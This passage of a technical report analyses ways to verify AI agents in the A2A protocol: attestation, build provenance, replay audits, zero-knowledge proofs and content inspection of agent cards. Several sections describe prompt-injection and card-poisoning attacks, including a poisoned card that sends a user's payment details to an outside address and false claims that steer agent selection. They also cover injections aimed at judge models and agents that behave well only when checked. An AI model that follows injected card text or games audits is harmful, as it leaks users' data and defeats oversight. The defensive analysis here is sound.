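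The nonce shows that the signature is recent, but the measurement may be much older because the hardware typically takes it at launch. Birkholz and colleagues note that a nonce doesn't reveal how long ago the measured values arose. An intruder who exploits a bug in the running planner may leave the launch measurement unchanged.

Some machines use a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) instead, a security component with registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

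```text
register_new = SHA-256(register_old || hash_of_next_component)
```

Each stage of the start-up measures the next one before handing over control. A tampered bootloader could misreport the operating system it loads, but the firmware has already recorded the bootloader's hash.

Sokolov tested a version of this exchange that binds an agent's recorded outcome, instead of its key, to the report. The check passed when the software state was correct and the nonce was fresh. It failed when Sokolov changed the value that stood for the model, replayed an old report, or attached a forged outcome to a valid report. The test used an emulated TPM and a made-up digest in place of a real model file, so it shows that the protocol works but doesn't test the strength of real hardware.

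A public agent card is the same for every reader, so it can't contain evidence that responds to each reader's nonce. Northway can instead send the evidence in each session, or it can show all its customers a signed result from the verifier until that result expires. Birkholz and colleagues call the second option the passport model. It also keeps the raw evidence from customers, which is useful because a list of exact software versions would help an attacker look for weak ones. A2A has no standard card field for the evidence or the signed result, so the parties would have to agree on an extension.

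Attestation would also fix a weakness in Zhou's capability certificates, where the parcel company has to accept whatever list of current tools Northway's side sends. If the measured program compiles the list and the hardware signs its hash, a dishonest operator can't simply keep sending the old list.

### From source code to measurement

A measurement is only a hash, so a match is useful only if the parcel company knows which program the expected value belongs to, and preferably which source code that program came from. Build provenance links the expected value to the program and its source code.

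Three open projects share the work. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) specifies what a build record should contain and how well the build service has to protect it from the developers who use it. The in-toto framework provides the format. Sigstore lets the build service sign with a certificate that lasts only minutes and enters the signature in a public transparency log, so nobody has to guard a long-lived key. A record for Northway's planner, without some required fields, might look like this:

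```json
{
  "subject": [
    { "name": "route-planner.img", "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c..." } }
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "git+https://code.northway.example/planner",
          "digest": { "gitCommit": "4be1..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": { "builder": { "id": "https://builds.example/hosted" } }
  }
}
```

According to the record, this build service made the image with hash `9f2c...` from commit `4be1...` of the source. The hash of an image file usually differs from the measurement that the hardware takes when it launches the image, so someone also has to calculate the expected measurement. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's protected virtual machines, lists an open-source tool for this. The measurement may cover only the first software loaded into memory, in which case that software has to check the rest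 of the disk, including any model stored there.

For the route planner, the whole chain is:

| Link | Evidence | Whom the parcel company has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code to image | Signed build record | The build service |
| Image to expected measurement | A calculation anyone with the image can repeat | Nobody, if it repeats the calculation |
| Expected measurement to running planner | Hardware-signed report | The chip maker |
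| Running planner to session | The planner's public key in the report | The measured program, which has to keep its private key secret |
| Session to card | Host name in the signed card | Northway, and the authority that certified the host name |

If Northway swaps in a cheaper model, the third link breaks, provided the measurement covers the model file. The parcel company can also check the card's statement that the agent does not store addresses, which neither a signature nor a certificate could support. A reviewer can read the source code to see what the planner does with addresses, and the chain shows that the reviewed program is the one now running. The review is still necessary because a program with a perfect build record may store every address it receives.

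The last link is necessary because attestation identifies a program but not its owner. If the planner's image is public, an impostor can run the real planner on suitable hardware and produce a valid report. Birkholz and colleagues similarly warn that a manufacturer's endorsement may not be enough to authorise access, since a company may want to admit only the machines it owns.

Northway may not want to publish its code. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) offers a compromise in which an open-source wrapper runs in the TEE and loads the private agent as a secret input. All messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper, which applies a public set of safety checks. The customer gets a new report with every reply, containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the request and the reply. The parcel company could be confident, for example, that a filter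 for leaked addresses had run, but it would learn nothing about how Northway plans its routes or whether the filter catches everything.

### Attested inference and the closed model

Companies can already rent the hardware. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud and Amazon's AWS were promoting protected computing for AI by 2024, and Google announced protected cluster nodes with Nvidia's H100 GPUs in May 2025. Phala Network offers dstack, a kit for running ordinary software containers under Intel's TDX, and developers have used it to host a front end for language models.

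Systems built specifically for agents seem to be at an earlier stage. *Who Governs the Machine?* describes the Trusted Agent Platform, which puts several agents into one protected virtual machine and combines their measurements into a single attested identity. CrossGuard, which the survey *AI Identity* (2026) covers, lets agents on Intel and AMD hardware attest to each other across different clouds. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) checks a caller's key, certificate and attestation before the receiving agent's model sees the request. This order makes sense because text from a caller who fails the checks never reaches the model. So far, ATI has run only in a simulation.

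For many agents, the chain stops at a closed model. Suppose Northway's planner sends each request to a commercial language model over the internet. The measurement covers the planner's program and perhaps the name of the model it calls, but the model runs on the provider's machines. The provider could replace the model under the same name, and could keep the addresses it receives regardless of what Northway's source code does. To extend the chain, the provider would have to attest its own inference and pass on the evidence. Zhou wrote in March 2026 that the necessary hardware was unavailable in most deployments of language model APIs. *AI Identity* mentions another approach, SVIP, which aims to show that a particular model produced a particular output.

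### Attestation keys taken from real hardware

The chain also depends on the hardware keeping its key secret. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers showed that it can fail to do so. Intel acknowledges that two of their attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, can expose the attestation keys of SGX, its older TEE. Both affected an older generation of servers.

In October, a third attack extended the problem to current machines, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in *TEE.fail* that they extracted an attestation key from an Intel server whose official status was fully up to date. They could then sign reports for SGX or TDX software that ran without any protection. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for protected GPUs while running workloads outside a TEE, using evidence from a different computer. The attack affected all applications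 that relied on dstack for TDX's guarantees. On AMD's SEV-SNP, they extracted signing keys from cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine.

The vendors did not promise a fix. Intel's security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of SEV-SNP and adds that the company plans no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, an update to existing processors can't repair the underlying weakness. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which proposes a defence, also says that the repair needs new hardware.

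The vendors' position is defensible for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about other tenants or remote intruders. It is much harder to defend for the parcel company, which wants protection from Northway itself. Northway has physical access to the server if it keeps it in its own office. If the planner runs in a large, well-guarded cloud data centre, Northway's staff can't reach the machine, and a physical attack would probably need an insider at the cloud company.

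*TEE Anchor* therefore has both the chip maker and the organisation that operates a machine endorse it. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects are introducing location checks or lists of approved processors. These measures are sensible, but somebody has to certify where each machine is, so the hardware evidence again depends on trusting a third party.

Physical security doesn't stop every attack, either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack on AMD's Milan processors that extracted the root secret behind their attestation keys. A verifier can refuse reports from Milan chips, but its operator couldn't have known to set that rule before the attack was discovered.

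### Replaying the agent's work

An auditor can also check an agent's behaviour without special hardware. In Zhou's scheme, the auditor reruns the declared model on a recorded request with the same settings and compares the new output with the old one. In one test, an agent had a valid certificate and named the right model but secretly returned an attacker's text. The agent passed the certificate check, but the output from the rerun didn't match the agent's text at all.

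Replaying every request would double the work, so an auditor would normally take a random sample. Let *p* be the share of requests on which a substituted model gives an answer different enough to fail the comparison. One random check misses the substitution with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor chooses a small number α and, after *n* passes, rules out every *p* that would have made such a clean record less likely than α. The remaining values satisfy:

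```text
(1 − p)^n  ≥  α
   1 − p   ≥  α^(1/n)
       p   ≤  1 − α^(1/n)
```

(Zhou's proof sketch prints the first inequality the wrong way round, but the result is correct.) With α = 0.05:

```text
n = 59:    1 − 0.05^(1/59)   =  0.0495    about 5%
n = 299:   1 − 0.05^(1/299)  =  0.00997   about 1%
```

These are the smallest samples that bring the bound below 5% and 1%. An agent that diverges on more than 1% of requests would pass all 299 checks less than 5% of the time. The probability that a passing agent is honest also depends on how common dishonest agents are, so passing doesn't make an agent 95% likely to be honest.

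The bound works well against a complete switch to a cheaper model but poorly against a rare, targeted attack. If the planner handles 1,000 requests a day, a 1% rate still allows ten bad answers a day. An agent that misbehaves on one request in a thousand would pass all 299 checks about 74% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the sample represents the requests that matter and that the agent can't recognise a check and behave well for it. An auditor can achieve this by choosing past requests at random. The recorded inputs must be genuine, which is why Zhou has the sender sign a hash of each one. The auditor needs access to the same model version, and the agent must not change after the test.

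This approach also assumes that the comparison catches the differences that matter. Zhou's main measure, CharMatch, counts the positions at which two texts have the same character and divides by the length of the longer text. A route with one altered delivery address could score above 0.98 and pass even a strict check. But an extra character at the start shifts everything after it and can make two nearly identical texts look unrelated.

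#### Nine models and their repeatability

Replay is useful only if an honest model gives much the same answer twice. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers on six types of task at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimise random variation. The table gives each model's average CharMatch between its repeated answers, where 1 means identical.

| Model | Average match with itself |
|---|---|
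| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

The highest score is 5.8 times the lowest. These models are old, so the spread is more informative than the ranking. The study as described, with 100 prompts repeated ten times on nine models, should take 9,000 calls, but Zhou reports 5,400.

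Answers from different models matched at 0.114 on average, so there is a signal, but it is noisy. At the best single threshold, 0.146, the rates of false alarms and missed substitutions still add up to about 43%. The gap between same-model and cross-model scores was narrowest for JSON, the format Northway's planner returns. Zhou suggests combining four measures of similarity and flagging an answer that fails any of them. This should catch more substitutions but also raise more false alarms.

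The bound requires a perfect record, so false alarms are a serious problem. An honest planner whose repeated answers fail the comparison 5% of the time would pass all 59 checks only about 5% of the time. An auditor who tolerates a few failures needs a different formula and a larger sample.

Zhou also trained hidden backdoors into three small open models and reports detection rates of at least 90% in every configuration. The training changed the models' ordinary answers so much that the models were easy to tell apart from the originals. Zhou leaves open whether a more careful attacker could avoid this.

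Replay also covers only one agent at a time. If Northway's planner gets its traffic data from another agent whose model can't reproduce its answers, an auditor can confirm that the planner handled the data correctly, but not that the data came from the declared model. The same doubt applies to every agent further down the chain. Zhou recommends using the most repeatable models in the middle of a chain, or adding a checkpoint there, such as human review or a TEE.

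### BAID's proof of the program

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2025) replaces the auditor's repeated run with a mathematical proof. Its system, BAID, includes a cryptographic commitment to the agent's program (in effect, a hash) in the agent's identity. The agent runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which produces a proof that the committed program turned certain inputs into a certain output. A verifier can check the proof without seeing the private inputs or running the program again.

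BAID builds its proof in stages. The first stage shows that the operator's face matches the registered owner's. The second stage shows that the agent's configuration file has the hash recorded on a blockchain. Each turn of the conversation then gets a proof that also verifies the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a turn. On an ordinary laptop chip, a proof took 15 to 40 seconds to produce and 14 to 93 milliseconds to check.

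These proofs leave out the language model. Zhou describes BAID as proving the model's entire computation, but in the published protocol the agent calls a remote model and proves only that the reply came from a particular server over an encrypted connection. The parcel company would know that the reply came from, say, OpenAI's server and that the planner's program processed it correctly, but not which model wrote the reply. Hardware attestation of the planner doesn't cover a closed model either.

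Zhou's objection that BAID misses tools the agent acquires later is mostly right. BAID hashes both the program and the configuration file, so the file's hash would change if Northway added a tool to it, but neither hash would change if the agent discovered a tool while running. A launch measurement in a TEE has the same gap, unless the measured program reports its current tools.

### A faithful program with a hostile input

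All these methods can confirm that the right program ran, but that program can still follow instructions hidden in its input. Suppose a customer's delivery notes for a parcel include an instruction to send the full list of stops to an outside address. The approved planner passes the notes to the approved model, which follows the instruction. The measurement still matches, and BAID's proof is still valid. Replay would probably pass too, because the same model is likely to do the same thing with the same input.

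*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) tries to close this gap for agents on supercomputers by attesting to behaviour as well as software. Its system, AEGIS, derives constraints from the job that the user authorised and checks whether the agent's observed actions satisfy them. For the route planner, the constraints could allow it to look up bridge heights and return a route, but not to message an unknown address. They would help less if the delivery notes led the planner to put one customer last, because the job allows it to return a route.

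## The view that a signed card can still deceive and its content must be inspected

A hostile delivery note reaches the planner only after the parcel company has given it a job, but a card's text reaches the orchestrator's model while the model is still choosing an agent. Suppose a rival of Northway publishes a card for its own route planner and falsely states in the description that Northway is about to close. The rival signs the card with its own key, and both the signature and the certificate for its domain are valid. The orchestrator's model reads the description and sends the van's stops to the rival.

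Sceptics of the cryptographic measures see the main danger as the effect of a card's text on the model that reads it. A malicious publisher can validly sign its own text, so they want software to inspect the text before the orchestrator uses it. Supporters of signing accept part of this. Ghumare ranks client-side signature checks above any other security measure, but also tells developers to treat the card as untrusted input. The A2A Project attaches a similar warning to its sample code.

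### False claims and flattering descriptions

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested a close equivalent of the rival's card in *Standing, Not Truth*, with software packages in place of agents. An AI agent had to choose between two packages after reading their catalogue entries. One publisher's description contained a false claim about the other package, such as that its developers had stopped maintaining it, but no instructions to the agent.

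In one set of 72 choices, the agent took the lying publisher's package every time. With a valid signature attached, it still did so 69 times, and half of its replies cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. This suggests that an orchestrator should check signatures in ordinary code and keep the result out of the model's context, because the model may treat proof of who signed a claim as evidence that the claim is true.

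Susceptibility varied widely between models. When the agent had to call an installation tool instead of writing an answer, GPT-5.5 never installed the lying publisher's package in 72 trials, while Claude Opus 5 installed it in 43. Louck and colleagues found that larger or newer models were not consistently more resistant, so the parcel company can't assume its next upgrade will solve the problem.

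The attack was weaker when the agent had evidence of its own, but it often still worked. When the agent chose between product listings by star rating, false claims about what the ratings meant changed only 4 of 59 choices. But when it chose a package by the release date and deprecation flag in the package's catalogue entry, it still followed the false claim 45 of 72 times. In one reply, the agent reported both dates correctly but still installed the wrong package. Agent cards give a model little to check such claims against, because they have no standard field for how well an agent works or whether its publisher is still in business.

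A publisher may be able to sway an agent's choice without lying. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026) gave two older models, GPT-4o and Gemini Pro, a list of agent cards and 106 requests to book flights. The models chose a card with a positive description over one with a negative description about 98% of the time. That may be sensible, since a negative description could be a warning. Repetition had a more worrying effect. When one of two otherwise matching cards repeated the same description three times, the models chose it 89.6% of the time and gave the remaining requests to a general orchestrator agent. They never chose the card with the single copy, though it contained the same information.

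MCP tools have the same weakness. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that editing a tool's description could make GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use it more than ten times as often as an identical tool with the original description. Adding usage examples, which MCP's own guidance recommends, was one of the edits that increased use. An inspector therefore can't simply reject all text that makes a model more likely to choose an agent, because good documentation does that too.

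### Two demonstrations

The test equipment maker Keysight simulated a more direct attack in March 2026. In its *Agent Card Poisoning*, a host agent (the orchestrator) downloads and stores the cards of remote agents before it has any work for them. A user then asks it to book a hotel, giving a name, travel dates and payment card details. The host puts the request, all the stored agent cards and a list of its own tools into one prompt. One agent card's description contains instructions to the model, which follows them and sends all the booking details to an outside address. The host then delegates the task to the hotel agent as usual, so the user may never notice.

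The attack depended on how Keysight had built the host, whose tools could send data to any web address and run Python code. A host that could contact only the address in the chosen card would have blocked this leak, even with the poisoned text in its prompt. Keysight's post shows that the attack can work, but it is little evidence of how often, because it describes a single scenario and gives no success rate. The post also does not name the model, and it promotes a product that includes the attack as a security test.

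LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* (Neaves, 2025) was an earlier demonstration that targeted the choice of agent. Neaves set up four dummy agents on one machine, including a currency converter and a rogue agent whose card exaggerated its abilities and contained a request for priority. When given a question about converting pounds to dollars, the host's model reasoned that the currency converter was the most appropriate agent but chose the rogue one. Neaves shows only this query, with an unnamed model, an old card format and prewritten replies from the agents.

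In LevelBlue's scenario, a hacker takes over a legitimate agent and rewrites its card to attract every task. Checking the card's signature would reveal the change if the hacker couldn't use the signing key, but it wouldn't help if a malicious publisher had signed the same text from the start.

### A survey of 310 public cards

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested a card from each of 36.1 million registered domains in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, to find out what real cards contain. They received 310 valid cards. The survey probably missed many agents, because a company may put its agent on a subdomain such as agent.northway.example or list it only in a registry.

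Two annotators independently labelled each card benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310. Because both called most cards benign, they would have agreed on about 84% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for this, was 0.804, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious. After discussing them, the annotators settled on these labels:

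| Label | Cards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 282 | 91.0% |
| Suspicious | 27 | 8.7% |
| Malicious | 1 | 0.3% |

The one malicious card belonged to a cryptocurrency agent. Its description was ordinary marketing text except for an instruction to put the agent first whenever a model recommended tools of its kind. This is an attempt to steer the orchestrator, but it is much less serious than stealing payment details. The annotators labelled only the text and did not test the agents, so a card labelled benign could belong to a publisher who sells every address it receives.

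### Ten ways to poison a card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide card manipulation into ten classes, which they sort into three groups according to the attacker's aim. The examples here apply these classes to a route planner.

| Aim | Attack class | Possible form in a route planner's card |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | Commands addressed to the orchestrator's model |
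| | Ranking manipulation | An accuracy figure without evidence, or a claim to lead the industry |
| | Evaluator manipulation | A request for a clean verdict, addressed to a security checker |
| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | A "route planning" skill that really collects addresses |
| | Skill chaining | One skill that reads customer lists and one that sends files, each harmless alone |
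| | Out-of-context skills | A cryptocurrency transfer service |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Commands written with look-alike characters |
| | Context pollution | Pages of harmless text around one command |
| | URL pivot | An address that redirects to a different server |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details |

An attacker can combine classes, and some are of little use alone. Look-alike characters, for example, mostly serve to hide a command or a false name.

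An inspector who reads only a card's text can notice a skill that sounds implausible or contradicts the rest of the card, but can't detect a plausible lie, such as a false claim by Northway that it doesn't store addresses.

### Three layers of inspection

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues propose SECCARD (Secure Card Analysis for Risk Detection), a system that checks a card before its text can influence the orchestrator.

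1. **Schema.** Ordinary code discards any file that lacks one of A2A's eight required fields or has a malformed structure.
2. **Fixed rules.** A program replaces look-alike characters with standard Latin ones and checks the card for seven kinds of warning sign: commands, ranking claims such as superlatives, sensitive actions, suspicious addresses, invisible or deceptive characters, excessive length, and skills whose wording has unusually little in common with the agent's description. Each sign adds points. A total of 3 to 7 makes a card suspicious, and 8 or more makes it malicious.
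3. **Language-model judge.** A separate model reads the main text fields and gives its own verdict.

The fixed rules always give the same result for the same card, and text in the card cannot override them. But they only match patterns and do not interpret meaning. They rated the cryptocurrency agent's card as only suspicious, based on its superlatives and unsupported accuracy figure, while the language-model judges detected its attempt to steer recommendations and rated the card malicious.

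The judge has no tools, no memory and no earlier conversation, so hostile text that takes it over can't send data anywhere. SECCARD puts the card between markers that label it as untrusted and limits the input to 6 kilobytes, which fits the complete text of more than 95% of the surveyed cards.

The published list of fields that the judge reads is incomplete for version 1.0. It includes the old top-level `url` but not `supportedInterfaces`, where current cards put their addresses. It also omits the free-text descriptions inside `capabilities` and `securitySchemes`. An attacker could put commands in one of those descriptions, where only the fixed rules would examine them, and the commands could then reach the model of any orchestrator that pastes in the whole card. The safest arrangement is to give the orchestrator's model only text that the judge has also read.

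SECCARD lets each company decide what to do with a suspicious card and how to weigh the rules against the judge. Other tools combine similar methods. Cisco's *The Rise of Agent Networks* describes an A2A scanner that uses known attack patterns, specification checks, behavioural rules, tests of the agent's address and a language model.

### Nine judges on three sets of cards

All the detection rates that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report are for the judge alone. They gave the same prompt to nine models and tested each on three sets of cards:

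- the 310 real cards, with the 27 suspicious cards and the malicious one counted together as untrusted
- 600 altered cards, made by inserting each of the ten attacks into 60 benign real cards, with the 60 originals as controls
- 260 synthetic cards, written by a language model to contain attacks of varying subtlety

Scoring was stricter on the second and third sets, where a judge's rating of "suspicious" for a malicious card counted as a miss. The counts for real cards are derived from the published percentages.

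| Judge | Untrusted real cards caught (of 28) | Benign real cards flagged (of 282) | Altered cards caught | Synthetic cards caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25 | 14 | 97.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28 | 80 | 92.3% | 86.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 73 | 91.0% | 81.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 129 | 88.0% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 24 | 48 | 86.3% | 73.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 23 | 2 | 68.8% | 70.8% |
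| Llama 3.1 8B | 27 | 124 | 64.2% | 63.5% |
| Phi-4 14B | 28 | 131 | 56.8% | 42.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27 | 42 | 33.7% | 25.8% |

On real cards, Phi-4 caught all 28 untrusted ones but also flagged nearly half of the benign ones, so a high catch rate means little on its own. Several judges had difficulty detecting subtle self-promotion. On the synthetic cards, GPT-5.5 caught 86% of ranking manipulation, while Phi-4 and Mistral Nemo each caught 17%.

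GPT-5.5 was the best judge overall, but many of its flags on real cards were still wrong:

```text
untrusted cards flagged:   25 of 28
benign cards flagged:      14 of 282
flags that were right:     25 / (25 + 14)  =  64%
```

That share depends on how common untrusted cards are. In the survey they made up 9%. If they made up 1% of the cards an orchestrator meets, the same judge would flag about 89 of 100 untrusted cards and about 490 of 9,900 benign ones, so only 15% of its flags would be right. If a company sent every flagged card to a person for review, that person would read mostly benign cards. If it rejected flagged cards automatically, it would turn away about one in twenty honest publishers, probably without telling them why.

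The headline false-alarm rate of 1.7% is lower, but it rests on one wrong flag among the 60 controls. The controls also seem to have been unusually easy. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 73 of the 282 benign cards in the survey but only 3 of the 60 controls, which were supposedly a random sample of those cards. A random sample should have produced about 15 flags. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite show similar gaps, which are unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.0% from the full survey is therefore a better guide to GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate in practice.

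These tests measured detection, so the 97.0% doesn't mean that SECCARD would stop 97% of successful attacks. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues did not give the cards to a working orchestrator and count how many misled it. Some of the 600 altered cards might have had no effect, and the few that the judge missed might have been the most effective.

### The case against relying on a judge

Defenders of cryptographic checks can cite these results, because every correct implementation reaches the same result when checking a signature, whereas the verdict on a card's text depends on which model a company chose as its judge. An attacker can also write text aimed at the judge. GPT-5.5 missed about 2 of 60 altered cards with this kind of evaluator manipulation and 4 of 35 synthetic ones, and Mistral Nemo missed about four fifths of each set. A miss doesn't prove that the text manipulated the judge, but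 the effect is the same if the orchestrator then trusts the card.

Isolating the judge from the orchestrator gives limited protection, because an injection can make the judge answer "benign", and the orchestrator then reads the poisoned card. According to Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, a successful injection against the judge doesn't affect the orchestrator and is itself evidence of malicious intent, but that holds only if the attack makes the judge behave oddly.

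Louck and colleagues ran into a related problem without any attacker. They used a language model to find the sentence in a package description that made a claim about a competitor. The input also contained the choosing agent's original task, which the model began to carry out. When they marked the text as data and told the model to disregard the task, it made a different error, deleting the user's own selection criterion in 6 of 28 cases. They solved the problem by removing the task from the input. Markers like SECCARD's are a reasonable precaution, but this is a reason not to depend on them.

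The cards in SECCARD's tests were fixed, but a real attacker who knows or guesses which judge a company uses can run that judge privately and reword a card until it passes.

A signature, by contrast, gives the parcel company a stable identity to act on. If a signed card turns out to contain hidden instructions, the company can block the key, warn other customers and show that the key's owner approved that exact text. This helps most when the key belongs to an identified organisation, which may lose a contract or face a lawsuit. Blocking an anonymous key achieves little, since the attacker can make another in seconds. This is therefore a much stronger argument for a list of accepted publishers than for a list of banned ones.

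### Content checks that need an identity

Louck and colleagues propose a content check that depends on knowing the publisher. It doesn't try to decide whether a claim is true, only whether the publisher has standing to make it:

```text
a claim is admissible if
    the speaker is also the subject of the claim, or
    the platform lets this speaker make claims of this kind
```

Northway may describe its own planner, but its rival may not announce that Northway is closing, even if that is true. In the tests, the system deleted the offending sentence and let the agent choose again. This stopped 130 of 131 previously successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. Labelling each description as its publisher's own statement had no effect, and the agent still chose the lying publisher's package in all 72 trials. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced this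 to 51.

The check must reliably identify who made each claim. A package catalogue records which account published each entry, and a signature from a known key could identify the publisher of a card from the open web. But the check still needs a language model to extract claims from prose, and different models give different results. On the same 600 pairs of honest entries, one model flagged six and another flagged four, with only two in common. The check also accepts anything publishers claim about themselves, including Northway's statement that it does not store addresses.

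Guirao Aguilera and colleagues call signatures and content checks complementary, because a signature shows who published a card and SECCARD assesses its text. A company could avoid much of the publisher's text by writing its own descriptions of agents, as Cartograph does for tools, but someone or something still has to read the publisher's text before describing an unfamiliar agent.

The parcel company should verify the signature before it inspects the text, since deleting a suspect sentence changes the canonical form and would make a valid signature fail. It can then store the verdict with the card's hash. Each judge in the SECCARD tests took at least a second per card, but the company does not need to inspect an unchanged card again until it replaces its judge or learns of a new attack. When the hash changes, the old verdict no longer applies, even if the new card has a valid signature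 from the same publisher.

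## Which attacks each measure stops

People who favour one measure tend to judge it by the attack it was designed for. A fairer comparison puts all four through the same ten cases, with the parcel company using each measure in a strong form:

- It keeps Northway's public key in its own store and refuses any card that this key hasn't signed.
- It requires a capability certificate of Zhou's kind from an independent certifier, and checks it whenever the planner asks for addresses.
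- It requires attestation from the machine that runs the planner, compares the measurement with one it already has, and sends addresses only over a connection tied to the attested key.
- It has a system such as SECCARD inspect each card before the orchestrator's model reads it.

In the table, "prevents" means the measure alone stops the attack before it does harm. "May prevent" means the result depends on a condition explained below the table. In the first three rows, the attacker changes the agent's address.

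| Case | Publisher signature | Capability certificate | Attestation | Content inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card altered in transit | Prevents | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing |
| Hacked web host, signing key elsewhere | Prevents | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing |
| Hacked web host, signing key on it | Nothing | Nothing | Prevents | Nothing |
| Lookalike publisher | Prevents | May prevent | Prevents | May prevent |
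| Old card replayed | Nothing | May prevent | Prevents | Nothing |
| False skill claim | Nothing | Nothing | May prevent | May prevent |
| Manipulative text from a genuine publisher | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | May prevent |
| Tool added after certification | Nothing | May prevent | May prevent | Nothing |
| Swapped model | Nothing | May prevent | Prevents, or detects later | Nothing |
| Honest card, dishonest agent | Nothing | Nothing | May prevent | Nothing |

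### Altered, copied and outdated cards

If an attacker alters a registry's copy of the card to send the addresses of the van's stops to another server, attestation stops the leak even if no one checks the card, because that server can't produce the expected measurement. If Northway has published its software, the attacker could run the genuine planner and pass, but the addresses would reach only a program that the parcel company has approved.

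The capability certificate doesn't stop this attack, because it covers tools, not addresses, and the attacker can copy it along with the rest of the card. None of the four phases in Zhou's check requires the server to prove that it has the certified private key. If a developer added that step, the certificate would stop this attack too.

The two hacked-host cases differ only in the signature column, because an intruder who can use the signing key can produce a false card that every customer accepts. In both cases, attestation helps only if the parcel company got the expected measurement from somewhere other than the card, since the intruder could replace a measurement stored there. If Northway had registered its card's hash with ANS, its monitor would eventually detect the change too. The intruder might instead leave the address alone and rewrite the description to attract every task, as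 in LevelBlue's scenario. Content inspection might then catch the new text.

Signatures and attestation protect against a lookalike publisher only if the orchestrator has dealt with the real one before. An orchestrator that has never dealt with Northway has neither its key nor a measurement, so it cannot use either method to identify the real publisher. A certificate could still help, but only if the certifier checks the company's identity and the orchestrator asks for that company's identifier. Content inspection can flag a Cyrillic letter in the name, but a word-for-word copy contains nothing to flag.

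The same attack can happen inside one organisation. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* gives the example of a malicious program in a company's own cluster that publishes a card claiming to be the payment processor. The remedy is easier there because the company runs every agent and can issue all the keys itself.

A replayed card still has a valid signature, but any capability certificate inside it may have expired. The publisher's signature also covers that certificate, because A2A keeps extensions inside the signed `capabilities` field, so an attacker can't put a current certificate into an old card. The client has to check both the signature and the certificate, including the certificate's dates, which Zhou's algorithm leaves out. If the certificate lasts a year, an attacker may still be able to replay the card for months.

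*A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) treats two problems as a single security challenge: unauthorised people adding hidden skills to a card, and clients using outdated configurations. These problems need different defences, because checking a card's signature reveals an added skill but not that the card is outdated.

### Ten nearly identical cards

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) tested six attacks on A2A's official sample software, adapted for travel, healthcare and finance. In the card-spoofing attack, a language model had to pick the genuine agent card from a list that also contained slightly altered copies. The attack succeeded if the model picked a copy, which happened about 82% of the time, averaged over several models.

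The published prompt shows the model ten cards, only one of them genuine, so random choice would fail 90% of the time, which makes the result less alarming than it sounds. A separate test varied the number of altered copies. The middle column, calculated for this report as a comparison, assumes one genuine card among the copies.

| Altered copies | Random choice would fail | Measured failure rate |
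|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 76% |
| 5 | 83% | 87% |
| 7 | 88% | 95% |
| 10 | 91% | 99% |

The models did little better than guessing in the main test and no better in this one. This isn't surprising, since little in the cards identifies the original. One copy differs only in its slightly higher version number, so a sensible reader might well prefer it.

Of the nine kinds of copy described in the published instructions, only the one with `.evil.com` added to its host name would have diverted tasks to an attacker. The other eight keep the genuine address and change something else, such as swapping one letter of the name for a look-alike or flipping a flag in `capabilities`. A model that picked one of these would still have sent its task to the real agent, so the result does not show that an attacker would have received 82% of the tasks.

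Li and colleagues did not test signatures, which are particularly well suited to stopping this attack. If the cards had been signed, ordinary code with the publisher's key would have rejected all nine kinds of copy, because each one changes a field the signature would cover. One version of the prompt includes an instruction to reject any card without a valid publisher signature. Because the sample cards have no signature field, a model following that instruction would have had to reject all ten.

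The only defence tested was NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which filters a language model's inputs and outputs. It was tested only against the four attacks that don't involve agent cards, such as flooding the system with unfinished tasks. Between 23% and 94% of those attempts still succeeded, depending on the attack and the setting.

### Claims and instructions from the publisher

If Northway falsely claims that its planner avoids low bridges, its signature doesn't stop the parcel company from believing the claim. But if a van later gets stuck under a low bridge, a saved copy of the signed card is evidence that Northway made the claim.

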